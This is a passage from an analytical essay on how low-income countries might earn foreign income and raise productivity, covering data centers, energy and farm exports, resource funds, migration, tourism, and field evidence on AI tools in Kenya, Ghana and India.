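A country earns little from hosting a data center unless it taxes the profits. In an illustrative case, a 100-megawatt site that runs at 80 percent of capacity and pays 6 cents per kilowatt-hour would spend about $42 million a year on electricity. Employing 150 people at $10,000 each would add $1.5 million in wages. If the operator rented out the computing power for $1 billion and made a profit of $200 million, a 25 percent tax on that profit would bring in $50 million, more than the electricity and wages combined. A tax holiday, which governments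 often offer to attract such projects, can therefore give away most of the benefit.

Even the largest data center campuses, the kind that big cloud companies build, provide only 100 to 200 jobs each, according to Under Development. It predicts that these campuses will go to places with abundant power and capital, such as the Gulf states. The African countries it considers best placed for smaller sites are South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Egypt, none of which is low-income.

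Most African data centers serve local customers, so they don't earn export income. They can still save foreign currency by replacing cloud services bought from abroad, on which Nigeria alone spends an estimated $850 million a year. But their owners have to import the servers and replace them every few years, which uses up part of the saving. A local data center may also be worth having because banks and hospitals need reliable computing.

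### Selling power, or things made with it

Ethiopia built large hydroelectric dams before it had enough power lines and customers to use all the electricity. In 2022 it began selling the surplus to bitcoin miners, who run computers around the clock to earn digital currency. The miners paid in dollars and needed almost nothing from Ethiopia except power. In the best year the sales brought in about $220 million. Demand from homes and businesses then grew, and within three years the government moved to phase out the contracts.

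It was reasonable for Ethiopia to sell bitcoin miners power that would otherwise have gone to waste, and the sales passed the export test for a while. But building a dam for bitcoin miners would be a mistake. Roughly half of Ethiopians still have no electricity at home, and bitcoin mines employ almost nobody while using power that could support jobs in factories or on irrigated farms.

Exporting clean energy to Europe has been disappointing. Namibia, which is richer than the low-income countries, planned a $10 billion project to make hydrogen with solar and wind power and ship it as ammonia. The German utility RWE had signed only a non-binding agreement to buy some of the ammonia, and withdrew in September 2025 because European demand was growing more slowly than it had expected. Under Development cites International Energy Agency figures showing that companies have announced plans to produce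 37 million tonnes of low-emission hydrogen a year by 2030, but only 4.2 million tonnes would come from projects that have financing or already exist. Buyers mostly want this hydrogen because of climate rules, so a change in EU policy can ruin a project in Namibia.

Iron is a safer product than hydrogen because it already has buyers. In April 2025, the Oshivela plant in Namibia began making iron with hydrogen instead of coal. If this works at scale, Namibia could earn more from its sunshine by making iron than by exporting hydrogen, and some other African countries with iron ore could do the same. But the plant employs only dozens of people.

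Mozambique has a much longer record with this strategy. The Mozal aluminum smelter near Maputo opened in 2000, used around 900 megawatts of mostly hydroelectric power, and became one of the country's largest exporters. In December 2025 its Australian owner, South32, announced that it would mothball the smelter in March 2026 because it could not secure affordable electricity beyond the end of its supply contract. A country that attracts a factory with cheap power can evidently lose it when other users will pay more or a drought leaves less power to sell.

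### Farmland employs more people

Export farming creates more jobs than mines or data centers do. Kenya's cut-flower industry earns over $800 million a year and employs well over 100,000 people, according to Under Development. Many of these jobs require little schooling, as jobs in Korea's wig factories did, and growers have to learn to meet the standards of demanding buyers. But flowers have to travel by air, so a country needs good flight connections as well as the right climate.

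Farming can't absorb workers indefinitely, because demand for food is limited. Selling processed food can raise income without creating many jobs. Madagascar grows about 100,000 tonnes of lychees a year and exports a fifth of them. Exporters Without Borders is backing a plan to freeze-dry some of the rest and sell the dried fruit for around $30 a kilogram. Under Development estimates that the plan would produce one $5 million plant with hundreds of employees, in a country of 30 million people.

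Unreliable power, expensive credit and food-safety rules are bigger obstacles for a chocolate factory in Uganda than rich countries' tariffs. Some critics blame those tariffs for the lack of food processing in Africa, but they explain little in the poorest countries, because the European Union has let in almost all goods from the least developed countries duty-free since 2001.

### Saving the money or handing it out

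Of these industries, only farming employs many people, so most citizens won't benefit unless the government spends the revenue well or gives it to them. A savings fund can help by keeping dollars abroad, where they don't push up local wages, and by providing money to spend when commodity prices fall.

Norway saves most of its oil revenue and aims to spend only about 3 percent of its fund each year. A poor country that did the same would wait a long time to benefit. Suppose a mine brings in $500 million a year for 20 years, and the government saves all of it at a return of 3 percent above inflation. The fund would then hold about $13.4 billion and could pay out about $400 million a year forever. But for 20 years none of the money would have gone to vaccines, roads or power lines, many of which would have returned far more than 3 percent a year.

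Saving makes even less sense for a government that borrows at the same time. Ghana set up oil funds in 2011 and kept money in safe foreign assets while it borrowed abroad at much higher rates. If a fund earns 2 percent and the government pays 9 percent on its bonds, every $1 billion in the fund costs the government $70 million a year. Ghana stopped paying most of its foreign debt in December 2022. A low-income country probably needs only a modest fund to cover a year or two of low prices, and should repay expensive debt before saving for later generations.

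A fund also can't limit spending if the government is unwilling to follow its rules. When the World Bank helped finance an oil pipeline from Chad in 2000, Chad agreed to put 10 percent of its direct oil revenue in a fund for future generations and spend most of the rest on areas such as health and education. Oil began to flow in 2003, but by January 2006, with rebels threatening the government, Chad had abolished the fund and allowed itself to spend the money on security. The World Bank suspended its loans, but oil prices were high enough for Chad to repay the pipeline loans early, and the agreement ended in 2008.

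Paying some resource revenue directly to citizens would put that money out of officials' reach. People who expect a payment also have a reason to ask why it shrank, and if the government needs some of the money back, it has to tax them and explain why. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce overall employment. But Alaska had working courts, banks and elections before it had a dividend, so its success is weak evidence on whether payments would make a corrupt government more honest.

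Paying mining revenue directly to citizens doesn't prevent a government from spending money it doesn't yet have. In Mongolia, both main parties promised voters cash from mining in the 2008 election. The government began monthly payments in 2010, borrowed against future mining revenue to fund them, and ended them in 2012. Direct payments don't prevent Dutch disease either, because families spend most of the money within the country.

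Population size matters as much as the design of the program. If Botswana divided $1 billion among its 2.5 million people, each would get about $400. The same amount divided among Congo's more than 100 million people would give each less than $10.

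## Can migration and tourism bring in enough income?

A migrant typically sends home $300 to $400 nine or ten times a year, according to figures from the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD) reported in Global Issues' *Money sent home by migrants nearly doubles in a decade* (2026). Mining revenue, by comparison, may come to only a few dollars per person in a large country. Migrants and tourism workers often have jobs that must be done in person, such as lifting a patient out of bed or leading visitors through a forest, so software alone can't replace them. But rich countries' governments limit how many migrants may come, and few poor countries attract enough tourists to live on the income.

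### The same worker in another country

Migrants earn more than people who stay in their home country, partly because migrants tend to be better educated. The place premium excludes this effect of education because it is the ratio of what a person earns abroad to what the same person would earn at home.

In *Bounding the Price Equivalent of Migration Barriers*, Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett (2016) estimated the wage premium for people who moved to the United States from 42 developing countries. They used records from around 2000 on about two million wage earners. They mainly compared men who grew up in the same country, some working there and others in the United States, all aged 35 to 39 with 9 to 12 years of schooling. For the median country, the men in the United States earned 4.5 times as much after adjusting for price differences.

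Migrants might also be more talented or ambitious than people of the same age, sex and schooling who stayed, so

$$\text{observed pay ratio} = \text{place premium} \times \text{effect of hidden differences}$$

Eleven studies that recorded migrants' pay before they left indicate the size of the second term. The largest gap they found was 36 percent, and dividing 4.5 by 1.36 still leaves a premium of 3.3. Clemens and colleagues, making their own cautious allowance for hidden differences, estimated a minimum of 3.5 to 4 for the median country (the paper gives both figures), 1.7 for Morocco and 16.4 for Yemen. They advise caution about estimates far above 10, since in very poor countries perhaps only unusually capable people can afford to leave.

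These ratios assume that migrants spend their pay at American prices, but a dollar sent home to a poor country buys more. At official exchange rates, the men in the United States earned 13.9 times as much as similar men in the median country. Few new factories or training programs could raise a worker's pay that much.

### How much money migrants send home

Migrants sent home $728.6 billion to low- and middle-income countries in 2025, 94 percent more than in 2016. By IFAD's count, these remittances were over four times all foreign aid and more than foreign companies invested in those countries. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2025) found that remittances exceeded aid and net foreign investment combined in both 2023 and 2024. Zawya's *Global FDI rises 6% to $1.6trln last year* puts foreign investment much higher, at $901 billion, but for a wider group of "developing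 economies" that includes rich ones such as Singapore.

Africa received $124.2 billion in remittances in 2025, compared with about $70 billion in foreign investment, according to Yicai's summary of the UN's *World Investment Report 2026*. Remittances are also steadier than foreign investment. When the pandemic began, foreign investment in poor countries other than China fell by more than 30 percent, while remittances fell by 1.6 percent, according to Under Development. In nine countries, remittances exceed total exports of goods and services, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ.

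Most of this money doesn't go to low-income countries. Africa's two largest recipients are Egypt and Nigeria. People from poorer countries often can't afford to migrate farther than a neighboring country, where wages may be only slightly higher.

Still, a fairly small number of migrants could bring substantial income to a country like Malawi. If 1 percent of its roughly 22 million people worked abroad and each sent home $3,300 a year, the country would receive about $730 million, nearly three-quarters of what it earns from exporting goods. Matching the $160 million from the 10,000 call-center jobs imagined earlier would take about 48,000 migrants, but many of them could be people a call center would not hire.

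Cheaper transfers would help too. Sending money digitally costs about 4.6 percent of the amount sent on average, compared with 7.3 percent for other services. By switching to a digital service, a migrant who sends home $3,300 a year would save her family about $90 annually.

### Why some visa programs are much larger than others

Japan has admitted nurses and care workers from the Philippines, Indonesia and Viet Nam under trade agreements since 2008, but only a few thousand have come. Nurses must pass Japan's licensing exam in Japanese, and only about 7 percent of candidates have passed, according to the Center for Global Development essay. If preparing each candidate cost $10,000, the cost per nurse who passed would be more than $140,000.

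In 2023 and 2024 Germany made it easier for foreign workers to come by lowering language requirements for occupations with shortages, letting some people start work before it had recognized their qualifications, and simplifying the rules for bringing family. It issued around 200,000 work visas in the first year. The contrast with Japan exaggerates what these reforms achieved, because the German figure covers every occupation and was only about 10 percent higher than the year before. But the contrast is still a good reason to look closely at the exam and language rules in a migration agreement before treating its signing as a success.

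The Gulf states admit far more workers, including many from low-income countries such as Ethiopia and Uganda. Workers there sent $161 billion abroad in 2025, as Pereira reports in *GCC remittances hit record $161 billion in 2025, highest globally*. Most have temporary visas and little prospect of settling, which gives employers control over them that some exploit. A government that wants better treatment for its citizens may have to accept that fewer of them will be admitted.

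Labor migration programs can end quickly. Britain opened its skilled-worker visa to care workers in 2022, and employers recruited more than 220,000 people from abroad. In 2024 the government stopped care workers from bringing their families, and in mid-2025 it closed the route to new applicants overseas, even though care employers still had over 100,000 vacancies. If a college in Malawi had started a two-year course for the British market in 2023, its first graduates would have finished too late to apply.

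The college would have been safer teaching skills that Malawian clinics and other countries also wanted. Emigration can leave those clinics short of staff, especially when those leaving are nurses whom a poor government paid to train. Clemens has proposed agreements under which the destination country pays to train both the nurses who leave and others who stay. Care assistants need less training, so their home country loses less when they leave.

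### Do closed borders encourage automation?

Pritchett, who worked on the place premium study, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that closed borders push rich countries to automate jobs that migrants would gladly do. In the earlier example, a robot costs $50,000 a year and replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000. If the employer could hire a migrant for $40,000, it wouldn't buy the robot, and the migrant would earn 20 times what the same job pays in Lilongwe. With the border closed, the employer buys the robot, which gives the robot's manufacturer more money to improve it and lower its price. That could eventually threaten the job in Lilongwe as well.

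The end of the bracero program offers a partial test. From 1942 to 1964, the United States let Mexican workers, called *braceros*, take temporary jobs, mostly on farms. At its height, the program supplied almost half a million seasonal workers a year. President Kennedy believed braceros held down the pay of American farm workers, and in 1962 his administration made them more expensive to hire. President Johnson's administration ended the program on the last day of 1964.

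Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, went through government archives to find out how many braceros each state had employed. They then compared states that had relied heavily on them, such as California and Texas, with states that had used few or none:

$$y_{st} = \alpha_s + \beta_t + \gamma\,(\text{after}_t \times b_s) + \varepsilon_{st}$$

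Here $y_{st}$ is farm wages or the number of American seasonal workers in state $s$ at time $t$, and $b_s$ is the share of the state's seasonal farm workers who were Mexican in 1955. The constants $\alpha_s$ and $\beta_t$ account for lasting differences between states and for national trends, so $\gamma$ shows whether wages or worker numbers changed more afterward in states that lost more braceros.

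In the researchers' model, if braceros had been 30 percent of a state's seasonal workers, losing them would raise wages by about 12 percent if farmers couldn't adjust, and by 3 percent if they could invest more but had to keep the same technology and crops. The data are inconsistent with both predictions. Wages in the states that lost the most braceros rose no faster than elsewhere, and farms there didn't hire more Americans.

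California's tomato growers bought machines instead. Harvesters that roughly doubled each worker's output had been available since the late 1950s, but few farmers had wanted them. Adoption shot up as soon as the braceros left. It did not jump in Ohio, which the change did not affect. Farmers had no comparable machine for crops such as strawberries, lettuce and asparagus, and production of most of these fell sharply and stayed low.

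This supports Pritchett's argument for jobs that a machine can already do, but it doesn't show that closing a border leads anyone to invent one. Care work today is more like picking strawberries in 1965 than harvesting tomatoes, because robots can't yet do the job. If a rich country keeps foreign care workers out now, some elderly people will probably go without care at first. A longer shortage would give companies more reason to develop the robots.

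### Competition for care jobs

AI could increase demand for migrant care workers by making rich countries richer. The US government already projects that the country will add 740,000 jobs for home health and personal care aides, more than for any other occupation, and about a third of home care workers in the US were born abroad. But *Under Development* points out that people who lose office jobs to AI may want care jobs too.

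Suppose a rich country needs a million care workers and its residents fill 700,000 of the jobs, leaving 300,000 for migrants. AI then displaces two million office workers, and one in ten of them moves into care. Only 100,000 jobs remain for migrants. Demand for care would have to grow by a fifth to bring that number back to 300,000. That much growth is more likely if AI's profits reach many households, or if the government taxes those profits to pay for care, than if a few thousand families keep most of the money.

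In the bracero study, Americans did not rush to take the farm jobs that Mexicans had left, but US unemployment was below 5 percent in 1965, so they generally had better options. Displaced office workers might have few better options and be more willing to take care jobs. Even if they didn't want those jobs, they could vote to keep migrants out.

### Why exporting workers hasn't industrialized the Philippines

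The Philippines has run the world's largest labor-export program since 1974. It receives about $40 billion a year in remittances, but no industrial takeoff has followed. According to *Under Development*, this is because families spend most of the money on consumption and housing, and because large inflows raise the exchange rate, a form of Dutch disease.

This is a fair objection to treating migration as a substitute for Korea's strategy, but it is too harsh on migration itself. The Philippines has just become an upper-middle-income country, and nobody knows how it would have done without remittances. When families spend remittances on food and housing, they also create work for shopkeepers and builders. Remittances also bring in foreign currency, which local services can't earn. The country in the earlier example, whose better services left it $800 million a year short of dollars, could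 cover the gap with remittances from about 240,000 migrants.

The main weakness of relying on migration is that the skills workers gain abroad may not help companies at home. A care worker in Manchester may become very good at her job without making any company in Manila more productive. Some migrants do bring knowledge home, such as the engineers who returned from Silicon Valley and helped start Taiwan's chip industry. India's IT companies also drew on Indians in the United States. But these migrants were highly educated and had skilled colleagues to hire when they returned. A care worker who comes home to Malawi might open a good nursing home, which would be useful but wouldn't start an export industry.

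Remittances can also pay for children's education. An earlier version of the bracero study cites research finding that the program increased investment in education and skills in Mexico. Such investment takes years to affect incomes, and some of the children may emigrate too.

### What tourists leave behind

Tourism lets people sell in-person work to foreigners without leaving home. African countries earned $42.6 billion from it in 2024. That was 41 percent of their service exports, a larger share than in any other region. People spend more on travel as they get richer, so an AI boom abroad could bring more visitors.

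Part of what tourists spend leaves the country. If a couple pays $1,000 for a night at a safari lodge, some of it may go to a foreign booking site, the lodge's foreign owner and the suppliers of imported wine. In small island economies, more than half of tourist spending typically leaves this way. Larger countries that grow their own food probably lose less. But if Africa as a whole lost half, it would keep about $21 billion, roughly a sixth of what it receives in remittances.

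Hotels, restaurants and tour companies employ many people with little schooling as cleaners, cooks, drivers and porters. But these workers can't easily serve more guests each, because guests are paying partly for attention. Luxury lodges advertise how many staff they have per guest. Rodrik's figures for American restaurants show that some hospitality businesses can improve quickly, but a chain that sells takeout has ways to save labor that a safari lodge doesn't. Online booking made the industry more efficient, but most of that gain went to companies outside the countries that tourists visit.

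Rwanda has done about as well from tourism as a low-income country could hope to. It charges $1,500 for a permit to see mountain gorillas, twice what it charged before 2017. Most of that is economic rent, since the gorillas cost far less than $1,500 per visitor to protect and few other places have any. Doubling the price can double the income per guide, but Rwanda can't keep doing it. It also can't sell many more permits, because only eight people a day may visit each group of gorillas. With 12 groups open to tourists, it could sell at most 96 permits a day, worth about $53 million a year, or less than $4 per Rwandan.

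The permits earn Rwanda more than that indirectly, because people who come for the gorillas also pay for hotels, drivers and meals. All visitors to Rwanda brought in around $650 million in 2024, a lot of foreign currency for a country of 14 million people. But this income is much less dependable than remittances. Rwanda's tourism revenue dropped by about three-quarters in 2020, while remittances to poor countries barely fell.

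War can keep tourists away for much longer than a pandemic. Sudan has more ancient pyramids than Egypt, but almost no tourists visit because of its civil war.

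## Can using AI make poor economies more productive?

AI might make people who stay in low-income countries more productive, whereas remittances and gorilla permits bring in money but do little for their productivity. These countries have too few doctors, engineers, farm advisers and well-trained teachers, and training enough of them would take decades. The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI can supply some of this expertise much sooner, for example by letting a nurse screen medical images that would otherwise wait for a specialist.

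The World Bank recommends that countries adopt existing AI tools, adapt them to local conditions, and only later try to advance the technology itself. Adopting can be as simple as a shopkeeper asking a chatbot to write an advertisement. Adapting takes more work. For example, PROMPTS, a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya, now uses a Swahili version of a language model that Meta released for others to modify. Advancing the technology by building a frontier model costs far more, and most countries can benefit from AI without doing so. This order makes sense, but few of the poorest countries seem to have started. By mid-2026, more than 80 countries had published national AI strategies, but Rwanda was the only low-income one.

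In announcing the report, the World Bank (2026) gave these estimates for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code:

| | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs at risk of automation | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Jobs that AI could make more productive | 16.2% | 18.7% |

On these figures, poorer countries face less than a third of the automation risk and have almost as much to gain.

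### How economists count the jobs

Both rows measure AI exposure, the share of jobs whose tasks AI could technically perform or assist. *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) describes the usual method. Researchers list the tasks in each occupation, in this case nearly 30,000 from a Polish classification of jobs. They score how well generative AI could do each task, using a survey of workers, expert review and AI models. Then they look at each occupation's average score and how much its scores vary between tasks.

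Suppose a payroll clerk's tasks all score about 0.7 out of 1. AI could do most of the job, so the job counts as at risk of automation. A shop assistant's tasks might range from 0.1 for stacking shelves to 0.8 for answering written questions. The shop still needs the assistant, so her job counts as one that AI could make more productive. Adding up the workers in each kind of occupation gives the national figures. Poor countries have few clerks and many sales workers and drivers, which explains most of the pattern in the table.

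This method overstates poor countries' prospects because it gives each occupation the same score in every country. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland have internet access, but only 4.3 percent of those in Guinea-Bissau do. In Mali, 12 percent of jobs are exposed to AI, but only a tenth of the people in those jobs are online, so just 1.2 percent of workers have both an exposed job and a connection. Gmyrek and colleagues also used skills surveys from 46 countries to show that people in poorer countries do less analysis and problem-solving than people with the same job title in rich ones.

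The office workers whom AI could replace, however, mostly do have internet access. Gmyrek and colleagues therefore expect poor countries to feel the disruption sooner than the benefits. Few jobs are at risk, but they are among the best these countries have, and in richer countries clerical work once brought many women into paid employment.

### Why another study finds more replacement

In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) used a language model to assess 18,797 work tasks separately for each of 124 countries, so the same task could score differently from one country to another. For each task in each country, the model classified whether current technology could take over a meaningful part of it at a reasonable cost, what kind of technology would do so, and whether it would replace labor or help the worker.

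The share of tasks that technology could take over ranges from 3.3 percent in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China. Rule-based software, which follows fixed instructions as a payroll program does, would take over more than half of these tasks in low-income countries and about a quarter in rich countries. AI is central to roughly 35 percent of these tasks in the poorest countries and more than 70 percent in the richest. Garg and colleagues find that where AI matters in low- and middle-income countries, it would mostly replace labor.

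That seems to contradict the World Bank's table, in which the jobs AI could improve outnumber the jobs it threatens by more than three to one. Much of the conflict arises because the World Bank classifies whole jobs, while Garg and colleagues classify tasks. Suppose a shop assistant's work includes answering customers' written questions, which AI can do by itself, but AI can't help with the rest of the job. The World Bank's method counts one job that AI could make more productive, while Garg and colleagues count one task that AI could take over. Both counts are correct, but neither shows whether the shop's owner will use the time saved to serve more customers or to employ fewer assistants.

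Garg and colleagues also leave out tools that help workers without saving much labor, which excludes many of the uses the World Bank has in mind. For example, a chatbot may improve a teacher's lesson plans without shortening her day. Their percentages are shares of a standard American list of tasks, so a task that hardly anyone in South Sudan performs counts as much as one that thousands perform there.

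The results depend heavily on how one model rated tasks. A second model's ratings of whether a task was exposed matched the first's only about 75 percent of the time. But in 11 of 12 countries, the country-specific scores were better than fixed scores at predicting how advanced firms' technology was, so the broad pattern deserves some trust. The pattern suggests that a ministry in a low-income country should consider ordinary accounting or customs software before it buys AI. The digital records such software creates would also make AI more useful later.

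### A business adviser that hurt weak firms

Field trials measure what happened when people used AI, whereas exposure estimates are educated guesses about what it could do. Few trials have been run in poor countries so far.

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues describe a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. They gave a randomly chosen group access to a business assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The published version reports no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. The assistant made results nearly 10 percent worse for owners who had been doing badly beforehand, and may have improved them by more than 15 percent for those who had been doing well.

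The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. According to the World Bank, struggling owners were more likely to follow generic suggestions that didn't suit their businesses. A price cut, for example, might help a shop with too few customers but ruin one that already sells almost at cost.

In the earlier call-center study, by contrast, beginners gained the most from suggestions based on the best agents' replies. The Kenyan shopkeepers had to judge for themselves which suggestions made sense, which takes skill that struggling owners tend to lack. General advice from AI may therefore widen the gap between firms, at least until AI can draw on detailed information about each business.

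### Weather forecasts in Telangana

Farmers in the Indian state of Telangana must decide what to plant before they know when the monsoon will arrive. In *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) tested whether a forecast of its arrival about 40 days ahead would help. They randomly assigned 100 villages to receive the forecast, 50 to receive insurance against a late monsoon and 100 to receive neither.

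Farmers responded sensibly to the forecasts. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, a summary of later results from the same experiment, reports that those who had expected the rains too early cut the land they planted by 22 percent, while those who had expected them too late planted 21 percent more. Spending on food was 7 percent higher in villages that received forecasts, or about 90 cents more per person a month. The effects on farm profits are much less certain, partly because severe floods hit the area that season.

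The World Bank describes the benefits more favorably, reporting that some farmers spent up to a third more on their farms and others saved as much as $560. Both figures match the 2024 results. NBER's *Weather Forecasts and Farming Practices in India* (2024) reports that the farmers who spent more earned no extra farm profit, because the cost of seed, fertilizer and other inputs offset the gain from planting more land. The farmers who saved as much as $560, net of debt, planted less and made less farm profit, but earned more from other businesses.

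It's also a stretch to call the Telangana experiment a trial of AI, because its forecast came from a statistical method that looks for a tipping point in local weather patterns. In 2025, the Indian government did use AI, working with the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative to send AI-based monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers four weeks ahead. University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change* describes these forecasts as a blend of two AI weather models, one from Google and one from a European forecasting center, with historical rainfall records. The Telangana experiment is good evidence that farmers will use an accurate forecast, whatever method produces it.

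### A math tutor and a health helpline

Rori, a math tutor that students in Ghana use by text message, combines scripted lessons with a language model and costs about $5 per student to run. In a trial with around 1,000 students in 11 schools, some schools added two half-hour sessions with Rori each week for eight months. Math scores at these schools improved by 0.37 standard deviations more than at the others, enough to move an average student to about the 64th percentile. The World Bank equates this to roughly an extra year of learning.

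That is a large gain for $5, but the students who used Rori also spent an extra hour a week on math, so the trial can't separate the effect of the tutor from the effect of the extra practice. This distinction may not matter to a school with no spare math teacher. The trial also compared only 11 schools.

Researchers tested PROMPTS, the Kenyan helpline, with about 6,100 women at 40 health facilities. Women at the facilities that offered it knew more about pregnancy and newborn care, prepared better for the birth and went to more routine appointments. Each improvement was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which would move an average woman from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The trial found no clear effect on whether women sought care for danger signs such as bleeding. It tested an earlier version of the service, which combined text messages and reminders with a help desk, so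 it didn't measure whether the newer Swahili language model does better or worse.

The evidence for most other AI tools for poor countries is weaker. The World Bank reports that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of their care.

### Who uses AI so far?

The World Bank estimates that in April 2025, nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, but only 0.7 percent of those in low-income countries did. The share was 4.7 percent in the lower-middle-income group and 5.8 percent in the upper-middle-income group. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries are online, so fewer than two in every thousand people there used ChatGPT. These estimates come from website traffic and may count some people in rich countries more than once because they use several devices, but even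 a large error would leave a wide gap. Internet users in high-income countries were about 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as those in low-income countries, whereas jobs in high-income countries are about three times as exposed to AI.

Newer data cover firms in somewhat richer countries. In a 2026 World Bank survey, about 20 percent of firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand had recently used a chatbot for business, compared with 34 percent in the United States. For more demanding uses, such as AI agents or automated workflows, the figures were 10 and 24 percent. Even among Nigerian firms that mainly keep handwritten records, 21 percent used AI in some form, mostly chatbots on a phone.

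None of the six countries is low-income, and the survey left out informal businesses and firms with fewer than five workers. More than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed, so the survey probably overstates how common AI use is.

New technologies reach poorer countries faster than they used to. According to the World Bank, rich countries started using steam engines about 80 years before lower-income countries widely adopted them. The delay was about 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But the effect on incomes depends on how soon poorer countries use a technology as intensively as the leading countries do, and for AI that could still take many years.

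### Power, phones and languages

Under a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable internet access, and nearly a third lack reliable electricity. Under Development reports that 13 percent of people in the region have no mobile broadband coverage, while another 60 percent have coverage but don't use it. One reason is that the cheapest internet-capable device costs the poorest fifth about a month's income.

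Together, these obstacles can exclude many more people than any one of them would alone. Suppose a tutoring program needs electricity, a signal, a phone and a child who can read, and half of all children have each of these, independently of the others. Only one child in 16 could use the program. Bringing electricity to every home would raise that to one in eight, which may not be enough on its own to justify the cost of the power lines. Reading ability is actually much rarer than this example assumes, since nearly nine in ten 10-year-olds in the region can't read a simple text.

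Some AI tools don't require users to have an internet connection. Ask Viamo Anything answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call, so callers don't need a smartphone or the ability to read. Nuru, a phone app, diagnoses cassava diseases from a photograph of a leaf. In one test it was more accurate than government farm advisers.

AI can also fail when local conditions differ from those in its training data. Even the largest language models do far worse in African languages than in English or French. Under Development describes a tuberculosis detector that had worked elsewhere but caught only about a quarter of the abnormal X-rays in a South African study. A skin-disease app had been about 70 percent accurate on its developers' own data, which showed mostly light skin, but in Uganda its top five suggestions included the right diagnosis only 17 percent of the time. Developers therefore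 need to test a tool on local patients when they adapt it, and a small market gives private companies little reason to pay for that.

### Why the expected gains are smaller

Economists often estimate AI's effect on national productivity by multiplying three numbers:

$$\text{productivity gain} \approx e \times a \times c$$

Here $e$ is the share of the economy's costs that comes from tasks AI could help with, $a$ is the share of those tasks for which firms use it, and $c$ is the share of costs it saves on them. Suppose $c$ is 25 percent everywhere. In a rich country where $e$ is 30 percent and $a$ is 40 percent, productivity rises by 3 percent. In a poor country where $e$ is 15 percent and $a$ is 10 percent, it rises by about 0.4 percent, one-eighth as much.

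The economist Daron Acemoglu used this approach to estimate that AI would raise American productivity by only 0.66 percent over ten years. Other economists have made more optimistic assumptions and found much larger gains. The World Bank applied the approach to 52 countries and expects advanced economies to gain more than twice as much as emerging and developing ones. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth during the 2020s from 4.1 to 4.9 percent a year in emerging and developing economies, and from 1.2 to 3.6 percent in advanced economies.

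An extra 0.8 points a year would make an economy about 8 percent larger after a decade. That would be welcome, but it is far short of the World Bank's headline claim that AI could let developing countries do in ten years what might otherwise take a hundred. Low-income countries would probably gain less than the average for this group, which also includes countries that use AI much more.

These estimates could be too low because they assume that AI use stays near current levels and measure savings on work that people already do. They largely leave out the benefit of new services, such as a phone service that answers questions from a farmer who has never had an adviser. The estimates would also change if AI spread from office work to physical work, though machines that capable could threaten jobs too.

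### Could AI repeat the success of mobile phones?

Many people hope that poor countries can use AI to leapfrog, or skip a stage of development that rich countries went through. Mobile phones are the usual precedent. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, fewer than one adult in 50 had a landline, yet mobile networks reached about half the region's adults within two decades. The mobile payment service M-Pesa lifted an estimated 194,000 households, or about 2 percent of Kenyan households, out of poverty.

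*Under Development* doubts that AI will follow the same path, partly because poor countries have less office work for it to speed up. This protects workers from losing their jobs to AI, but it also limits how much AI can raise productivity. The World Bank would reply that expertise is worth more where it is scarce. Helping each radiologist read twice as many scans could matter more to patients in a country with ten radiologists than in one with thousands.

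Whether AI helps depends on whether people can act on the information it provides. About 90 percent of American women with breast cancer survive for at least five years, compared with around 40 percent in South Africa. Detecting cancer earlier with AI would do little to close that gap where drugs are unaffordable and radiotherapy machines are rare. Similarly, programs that send advisers to farmers have often improved what farmers know and do, but their effects on yields and profits have been inconsistent because many farmers can't get credit or find buyers for a larger harvest.

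M-Pesa didn't depend on other services in this way. Someone with a basic phone could send money to her mother, and the transfer was all she needed. AI is most likely to have a comparable effect where people mainly lack advice and can easily act on it, such as when choosing a planting date or practicing fractions. It will do less for someone advised to see a surgeon when the nearest one is a day's travel away.

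Supporters of leapfrogging also argue that AI is useful enough to attract investment in the electricity and networks it needs. Under Development answers that electricity has been useful for 140 years, and about 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa still don't have it. This is a strong argument against relying on the market alone, but it doesn't weaken the case for governments to build power lines, which would be worth having even if AI proved disappointing.

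Critics also object that most of the profit from AI will go to the countries that own it. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for advanced AI. Foreign ownership limits how rich a country can become by using AI, but using it can still be worthwhile. Kenya, for example, benefited from M-Pesa without manufacturing phones. Foreign ownership becomes a more serious problem if suppliers raise prices once customers have no alternative. Free models that countries can run themselves offer some protection, although the share of major new models released this way has been falling since 2020.

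### A cheaper diagnosis doesn't pay for imports

Suppose an AI tool helps a clinic in Malawi find 1,000 more cases of tuberculosis a year. Patients who would have died may recover, which is reason enough to use it. But the clinic earns no foreign currency from diagnosing them, and it may have to import more medicine. An AI math tutor doesn't earn foreign currency either, so neither tool replaces the export income that factories earned for Korea.

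Such tools don't have to use much foreign currency, though. Tutoring a million children at $5 each per year would cost $5 million. Even if all of that went abroad, it would be about half of 1 percent of what Malawi earns from exporting goods. More money would leave the country if banks, shops and government offices came to depend on expensive foreign AI for their daily work, as in the earlier model of local accountants.

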